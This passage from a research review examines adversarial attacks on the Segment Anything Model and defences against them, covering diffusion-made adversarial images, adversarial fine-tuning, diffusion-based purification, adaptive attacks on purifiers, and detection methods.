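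There are good reasons to expect training on natural adversarial images to improve a model's accuracy, even if it does not make the model harder to attack. *NatADiff* (Collins, 2026) reports that a diffusion attack can produce images resembling those that classifiers get wrong without any attacker. Training on such images would give the model examples of the kinds of errors it ordinarily makes. The medical experiments by Zhang and colleagues also suggest this, since difficult images helped consistently only if the diffusion model could have produced them without an attack.

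Retraining could also make SAM robust, because it would at least cover the right kind of change. But Li, Xiao and Tang made their images only once, against the original SAM, and left its encoder as easy to disturb as before.

#### A test with fresh attacks

An experimenter could settle the matter by tuning SAM on adversarial images from one generator and then attacking the tuned model in several ways. As a control, a second copy of SAM should be tuned with the same settings on the same photographs, regenerated by the same generator without an attack. Any difference between the two models would come from the adversarial changes rather than from extra training or the generator's style.

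The experimenter would run new attacks on both models using 1,000 new photographs, first with the generator used in training, then with a different diffusion model, and then with PGD. All three attacks should use the same prompts, and people should redraw the outlines on the diffusion images without seeing SAM's masks. The results in the table are invented and show how many points of mIoU the tuned model scores above the control.

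| Clean pictures | Same generator | Other generator | PGD | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | +2 | +2 | +2 | Better accuracy, no added robustness |
| +2 | +15 | +3 | +2 | Robustness to one generator's changes |
| +2 | +15 | +12 | +2 | Robustness to natural-looking changes |
| +2 | +15 | +12 | +10 | Robustness to both natural changes and noise |

The second row seems the most likely outcome if the tuning has any effect on attacks, because a model can learn patterns specific to one generator, much as the models in *Robust SAM* may have learned patterns specific to one kind of noise. Without the second generator, the experimenter couldn't tell this outcome apart from the one in the third row.

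A weak attack can also make a model look robust. Retraining sometimes flattens or scrambles the gradients that an attacker follows, so the search fails even though damaging changes still exist. To check for this, the experimenter should also test the tuned model on the images made against the original SAM. If these do more harm than images made against the tuned model, the new attack has missed weaknesses. It also helps to run the search for more rounds and from several starting points, and to attack the encoder's embedding separately, without involving the decoder.

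The experiment would need a modest amount of computing time. If the difference in IoU between the two models has a standard deviation of 0.25 from picture to picture, 1,000 pictures give a standard error of about 0.8 points, which is small enough to detect a difference of 2 or 3 points. At ACA's speed of two minutes per picture, attacking both models with two generators would take about 130 hours on one graphics card, or 17 hours on the eight cards that Li, Xiao and Tang had. SAM's larger encoder would make the attacks slower. A first version could skip the tuning and attack ASAM itself.

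## Tests of input cleaning and detection

Retraining SAM can make it worse on ordinary pictures. The alternative is to clean each picture before SAM receives it and leave SAM's weights unchanged. Zhou and colleagues favour this type of defence because it preserves what SAM has learned. The most studied cleaner, a diffusion model, removes faint noise, though less reliably than researchers first reported, and may do little against changes made by another diffusion model.

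### Adding noise and removing it

*Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) introduced DiffPure, which first mixes the attacked picture with random noise, as in diffusion model training. A time $t^*$ between 0 (no added noise) and 1 (only noise) sets the amount. An ordinary diffusion model then denoises the mixture back to time 0, and the target model receives the result. The procedure is nearly the same as SDEdit, except that the aim is to recover the picture rather than edit it. The diffusion model can be trained without adversarial images or information about the target model.

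The added noise is meant to drown out the attack. At $t^*=0.1$, with the usual noise schedule, the noise is typically about 43 colour levels out of 255, relative to the picture, while an attack capped at 8/255 changes each value by at most 8. The denoiser can hardly separate the attack from the rest of the noise and removes most of both. Nie and colleagues also proved that the distributions of clean and attacked pictures become more alike as the noise increases.

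More noise also destroys more of the picture. If $x$ is the clean original, $\hat{x}$ the cleaned picture and $\delta$ the attacker's change, Nie and colleagues show that, with high probability,

$$\|\hat{x}-x\|\le\|\delta\|+\sqrt{e^{2\gamma}-1}\,C_1+\gamma\,C_2$$

Here $C_1$ and $C_2$ are constants, and $\gamma$ is zero at $t^*=0$ and grows with $t^*$. The last two terms represent the damage cleaning can do. The attack term doesn't shrink as $t^*$ grows, so this bound can't show that cleaning brings a picture closer to its original.

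The best $t^*$ was at most 0.1 for capped noise on CIFAR-10, but 0.15 for an attack that shifts pixels. In *Divide and Conquer* (2025), some of the attack remained at 0.2, and the content of the picture began to change at 0.4. With the usual schedule, the noise at 0.4 is as large as the whole range of colours, so the denoiser generates much of the result rather than recovering it from the input. Lin, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, warn that the denoiser can return a high-quality image of something else.

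*Divide and Conquer* adds more noise in the regions that matter most to the classifier and less elsewhere. This would be risky for SAM, since the most important region is probably the object whose outline the user wants. In *NADD*, Nguyen and Ta (2026) increase the noise throughout and report 44.23% accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, with perturbations capped at 4/255. That was 2.07 points above the previous best.

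### What cleaning does to outlines

Even classifiers lose accuracy when a diffusion model cleans images that haven't been attacked. Amerehi and Healy (2025), in *Defending Against Frequency-Based Attacks with Diffusion Models*, measured average losses on ImageNet of 8.6% for ResNet-50, 5.6% for a vision transformer and 6.8% for Swin-B. *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses* (2025) reports a loss of around 10%, compared with 3% for a cleaner that doesn't use diffusion.

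Small changes introduced by cleaning matter more to SAM than to a classifier, which can still recognize a dog if its ear looks slightly different. The difference in resolution makes these changes larger, since Amerehi and Healy's diffusion model works at 256 by 256 pixels and SAM at 1,024 by 1,024. If an operator shrinks the picture, cleans it and enlarges it again, an edge that moves by one pixel during cleaning moves by four in SAM's input. A sideways shift of four pixels hardly matters for a large object, but it lowers the IoU of an object 20 pixels wide to 16/24, or 0.67, even without an attack. Cleaning the picture in 16 full-resolution tiles would avoid the shrinking but take 16 times as long, and the tiles might not match at the seams.

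The cleaner also doesn't restore the original picture. In *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (Yuezhang and Wei, 2025), cleaning increased the average distance between attacked CIFAR-10 pictures and their originals from 1.08 to 3.64, and SSIM fell from 0.97 to 0.80. Some of this change may be harmless new texture, but SAM's mask will fit the cleaned picture, while the user wants to cut the object out of the picture they uploaded.

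*Universal Adversarial Defense in Remote Sensing Based on Pre-trained Denoising Diffusion Models* (2023) applies diffusion cleaning to aerial photographs, to protect classifiers and four segmentation networks that label land cover. To choose the amount of noise automatically, the method cleans 100 attacked pictures at each of 12 levels, from 10 to 120 steps out of 1,000. It then uses the FID formula to measure the distance between the target network's internal features for the cleaned pictures and those for unattacked pictures. The printed algorithm selects the level with the highest distance, which must be a mistake. In the classification tests, an iterative version of FGSM reduced ResNet-18's accuracy from 96.4% to zero, and cleaning brought it back to 66.5%. The attacker had not taken the cleaning into account.

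This way of choosing the noise assumes that the defender already has a hundred pictures from the attack. It also compares averages over many pictures, which may barely change when an edge moves by a few pixels. A version for SAM should at least check the IoU on clean photographs at every noise level.

*Towards Better Certified Segmentation via Diffusion Models* (2023) aims to guarantee that small perturbations won't change a segmentation model's output. A program adds random noise to many copies of a picture, a diffusion model denoises them, and the segmentation model labels the results. If enough copies give a pixel the same label, then with high probability no perturbation below a certain size can change that label. The changes in a natural adversarial image would normally exceed that size, so the guarantee wouldn't cover them.

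There seems to be no published test of diffusion cleaning on SAM.

### Stronger attacks on the cleaner

In the original experiments, DiffPure kept a CIFAR-10 classifier at 70.6% accuracy under AutoAttack with a cap of 8/255, about five points better than the best adversarially trained model of the same architecture. The attack was adaptive, so the attacker knew about the cleaner and computed gradients through it, but these gradients are hard to compute well. As with ASAM, they have to pass through many denoising steps, and DiffPure's noise also changes on every run. Attackers deal with the randomness by averaging the gradient over several runs.

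*Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) recommended PGD with full gradients, averaged over several noise draws, and found much lower robustness. In *ADBM*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2024) extended this to 200 PGD steps, averaging over 20 noise draws at each step. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 45.8%, compared with 71.3% in the original test of the larger classifier. Doubling the number of steps or draws made no real difference, so this type of attack had probably reached its full strength.

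Each picture requires 4,000 gradients, and each gradient passes through up to 100 denoising steps, so the attack may take too much computation to use against SAM. In the same study, however, a cleaner that denoised in one step was nearly as good as one that used 100. With the deterministic DDIM sampler, the one-step cleaner had 91.8% accuracy on clean pictures and 41.4% under attack, compared with 93.5% and 41.2% for the 100-step cleaner. Anyone who deploys a one-step cleaner to save time also reduces the computation needed to attack it.

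The ADBM team also built a better cleaner. An ordinary diffusion model learns to denoise clean pictures, while theirs learns to go from a noisy attacked picture to the clean original. During training, a share $k_t$ of the attacker's change disappears along the way:

$$x^{d}_t=x^{a}_t-k_t\,\delta$$

Here $x^a_t$ is the attacked picture with noise added. The share is 0 at the noisiest step and 1 at the end, where only the clean picture is left. The method raised robustness on CIFAR-10 by 4.4 points on average. The team trained it on noise computed with the classifier's gradients, so a version for natural adversarial images would probably need training on pairs of such images and their originals.

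#### The part played by chance

Yuezhang and Wei tested how much of the protection comes from the attacker not knowing which noise the cleaner will draw. They used the same noise in the attack and the test, which turns the cleaner into a fixed function. The table compares the resulting CIFAR-10 accuracies with earlier ones, all with a cap of 8/255, though the teams used different classifiers and numbers of attack steps.

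| Test | Noise in the test | Accuracy under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues, AutoAttack | New draw | 70.6 |
| Li, Sun and colleagues, PGD averaged over 20 draws | New draw | 45.8 |
| Yuezhang and Wei, PGD | New draw | 71.9 |
| Yuezhang and Wei, PGD averaged over draws | New draw | 59.3 |
| Yuezhang and Wei, PGD | Same as in the attack | 23.7 |

On ImageNet, with perturbations capped at 4/255, fixing the noise lowered accuracy from 63.7% to 29.5%, because the best attack depends heavily on which noise is drawn. Perturbations computed for two different draws had a correlation of only 0.08. Averaging raised the correlation with the ideal attack to 0.17, which is still low. There was an earlier hint of this in the DiffPure paper, where accuracy under attack fell from 70.6% to 39.9% when Nie and colleagues replaced their random denoiser with a deterministic one.

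Yuezhang and Wei count only 23.7% as genuine robustness. That is a little harsh for a service that draws new noise for every upload and keeps it secret, since a real attacker couldn't hold that noise constant. For such a service, the ADBM figure of about 46% is probably the better guide. But an attacker can often try again. If an image gets through with 30% of noise draws, uploading it five times gives an 83% chance of at least one success.

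Keeping the type of cleaner secret may not help much. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) examines eight cleaners, from simple blurring and JPEG compression to DiffPure. They protected against ordinary PGD but had similar weaknesses, so an adaptive attack computed through one DDIM-based cleaner could also work against the others.

### Why natural adversarial images may survive

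All of those attacks add noise of limited size. A cleaner moves a picture towards images that are likely under its diffusion model, and such noise is unlikely in a photograph. A natural-looking adversarial image is already likely under that model, so the cleaner should change it little.

Yuezhang and Wei give a simple model of this. Suppose pictures vary along some direction with variance $\sigma^2$. One cleaning step of size $h$ multiplies a change in that direction by

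$$1-\frac{h}{\sigma^2}$$

Photographs differ a great deal in lighting and shape, so the variance in those directions is large, while the variance for pixel-sized speckle is tiny. With $h=0.1$, each step multiplies a change by 0.5 if the variance is 0.2 and by 0.99 if it is 10. After five steps, 3% of the speckle remains, compared with 95% of the change in lighting. Real diffusion models are more complicated, but the team's measurements on them showed the same pattern.

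Other results only partly fit this account. Nie and colleagues say DiffPure can't handle colour changes. *NAPPure* (2025) describes a cleaner designed for blur, patches and warping as well as added noise, and it beat DiffPure by 8.19% on 512 ImageNet pictures. But DiffPure kept 55.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against an attack that shifts pixels, compared with 4.8% for a model trained on capped noise. Amerehi and Healy found that cleaning also worked against distortions in the middle and low frequencies, which are coarser than speckle. However, their attack penalised distance from the original image, so the changes stayed small.

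Cleaning could plausibly still work. A natural-looking image may fool SAM only because the attacker tuned its latent very precisely, so the slightly different picture that the cleaner always returns might be harmless. When Yuezhang and Wei cleaned one picture repeatedly with new noise, the results spread over a radius of 3.28, more than three times that of the region of attacks they examined. Wang saw the same effect while building AdvDiffEdit, the attack that needs only yes-or-no answers. Later denoising sometimes undid a change that had fooled the classifier, so the attack repeats the process until a change survives.

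That workaround also weakens the argument, because an attacker can select images that survive denoising. Diff-PGD does this by running a light denoising pass inside its search. Yuezhang and Wei's results also suggest that the images that fool a classifier form large connected regions, and that small random noise seldom moves an image out of them.

#### Diffusion attacks against three cleaners

Wang tested adversarial images against DiffPure and two older defences, HGD and R&P. HGD is a network trained to remove adversarial noise, and R&P resizes and pads the picture at random. All the images came from attacks on the classifier ViT-B that did not account for the defences. The table gives the success rate in percent.

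| Attack | Type | HGD | R&P | DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | Pixel noise | 1.6 | 7.3 | 20.9 |
| HSJA | Pixel noise | 2.0 | 6.6 | 17.7 |
| NCF | Colour | 29.6 | 33.6 | 30.8 |
| DiffAttack | Diffusion | 38.5 | 35.9 | 54.2 |
| ACA | Diffusion | 52.0 | 57.3 | 64.7 |
| AdvDiffEdit | Diffusion | 46.3 | 51.5 | 67.5 |

These two noise attacks hardly transfer to other models even without a defence, so the results don't establish that DiffPure stops pixel noise but lets diffusion attacks through. When Wang made the images against ResNet-50, they fooled other undefended classifiers only 7% to 8% of the time. DiffPure may have had almost nothing to remove, and its own damage to the pictures may have caused many of the errors in the 18% to 21%. The comparison lacks the error rate on clean photographs that have gone through DiffPure, which is needed as a control.

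The diffusion attacks still often succeed against DiffPure. If DiffPure alone causes errors on about a fifth of the pictures, the attacks add very roughly 35 to 45 percentage points to the error rate. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the same three attacks fooled undefended classifiers 55% to 62% of the time, about as often as they beat DiffPure here. The two tests used different surrogates and probably different targets, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no sign that cleaning removed much of the attacks' effect. An attack that included DiffPure in its search would presumably do better still.

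#### JPEG compression and rounding

Simpler cleaning methods take a fraction of a second. JPEG compression discards fine detail in blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, and bit-depth reduction rounds colours to fewer levels. If a program rounds to multiples of 16, the values 130 and 134 both become 128, so a faint perturbation that changes one to the other disappears. A shadow that lowers 130 to 100 remains visible, because 100 rounds to 96. Neither method should remove much of a diffusion attack that changes light or broad texture.

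*AdvAD* (2025) tests input cleaning on an attack that borrows the step-by-step process of diffusion but uses no trained generator. The attack kept an advantage over other faint attacks at most settings of JPEG compression and bit depth, and it ranked first or second against several cleaners, including a diffusion-based one. But it makes extremely small changes and doesn't redraw the picture, so these results are little evidence about images like ASAM's.

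### Preprocessing tests on SAM

In 2024, *Practical Region-level Attack against Segment Anything Models* listed input transformations among the defences that researchers should investigate. The tests since then have been weak. Zhou and colleagues changed the contrast and brightness of DarkSAM's images, and the attack still worked. *Vanish into Thin Air* notes that SAM 2 has no dedicated defence and tests oversaturated colour and "spatter", which simulates splashes on the lens. Strengthening these effects lowered SAM 2's mIoU on clean images but left it about the same on attacked ones.

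*Universal Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attacks on Promptable Concept Segmentation* repeats this on SAM 3 and SAM 3.1. As the effects grew stronger, clean mIoU fell from about 70% to 40%, while mIoU under attack stayed below 15%.

These experiments damage the picture rather than clean it. Splashes hide part of an object and leave the perturbation intact everywhere else, so there is no reason to expect them to help. The results show that not every disturbance breaks a universal perturbation, but they don't show how SAM would perform after JPEG compression, a trained denoiser or DiffPure. The experiments also use capped noise, which should be easier to clean than adversarial images made with diffusion models.

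Even an effective cleaner might not be worth running on every image. Like Robust SAM, it would lower the score on clean images, so it would raise the average score only if a sizeable share of images were adversarial. Hardly any service will receive that many adversarial images, so the operator would want to clean only the suspicious ones.

### Detecting adversarial images

One way to find suspicious images is to look for traces of a generator. AEROBLADE passes an image through the encoder and decoder of a latent diffusion model and uses LPIPS to measure how much it changes. Images generated by such a model change less than photographs do. This test might well flag ASAM's images, but it would also flag a photograph that someone had harmlessly edited with the same generator, for example to remove a stranger.

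Harmless edits can easily outnumber attacks. Suppose a service receives 100,000 pictures, of which 100 are adversarial and 10,000 were harmlessly edited with a diffusion model. A detector that flags 95% of images made or edited with a diffusion model, and 1% of other photographs, would flag 95 attacks, 9,500 harmless edits and 899 ordinary photographs. Fewer than 1% of its alarms would be attacks, even though it flags only 1% of ordinary photographs. A study of detection therefore needs to report a separate false-alarm rate for harmless edits, preferably ones made with the attacker's generator.

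A detector could instead check whether SAM's answer is stable. It would compare SAM's mask $M$ for the uploaded picture $x$ with its mask for the cleaned version $\hat{x}$:

$$D(x)=1-\mathrm{IoU}\big(M(x),M(\hat{x})\big)$$

A harmless edit should get a low score, because SAM outlines the same object before and after cleaning. Small objects would cause false alarms, since the four-pixel shift described above gives $D=0.33$ for an object 20 pixels wide. Ambiguous clicks would also cause false alarms, because SAM might outline the shirt in one version and the person in the other. The method would also miss an attack that survives cleaning, because both masks would be wrong in the same way.

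Detectors can also learn from examples, as the one in ForensicsSAM does, but a detector trained on adversarial noise may not recognise an image redrawn by a diffusion model. Dou, Gao and colleagues (2026) found in *AMRM-Pure* that a model that fills in hidden patches of an image reacts strongly to adversarial noise, because the noise disturbs the relations between patches. That reaction could be used to detect noise, but it would probably be much weaker for a good diffusion attack, which keeps neighbouring patches consistent with each other.

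The SCOOTER team informally tested whether GPT-4o could detect diffusion images. The results are hard to judge without knowing what share of untouched and harmlessly edited photographs GPT-4o would also reject. The attackers also weren't trying to fool GPT-4o. An attacker who knows which detector a service uses can add the detector's score to the loss and search for an image that fools both SAM and the detector.
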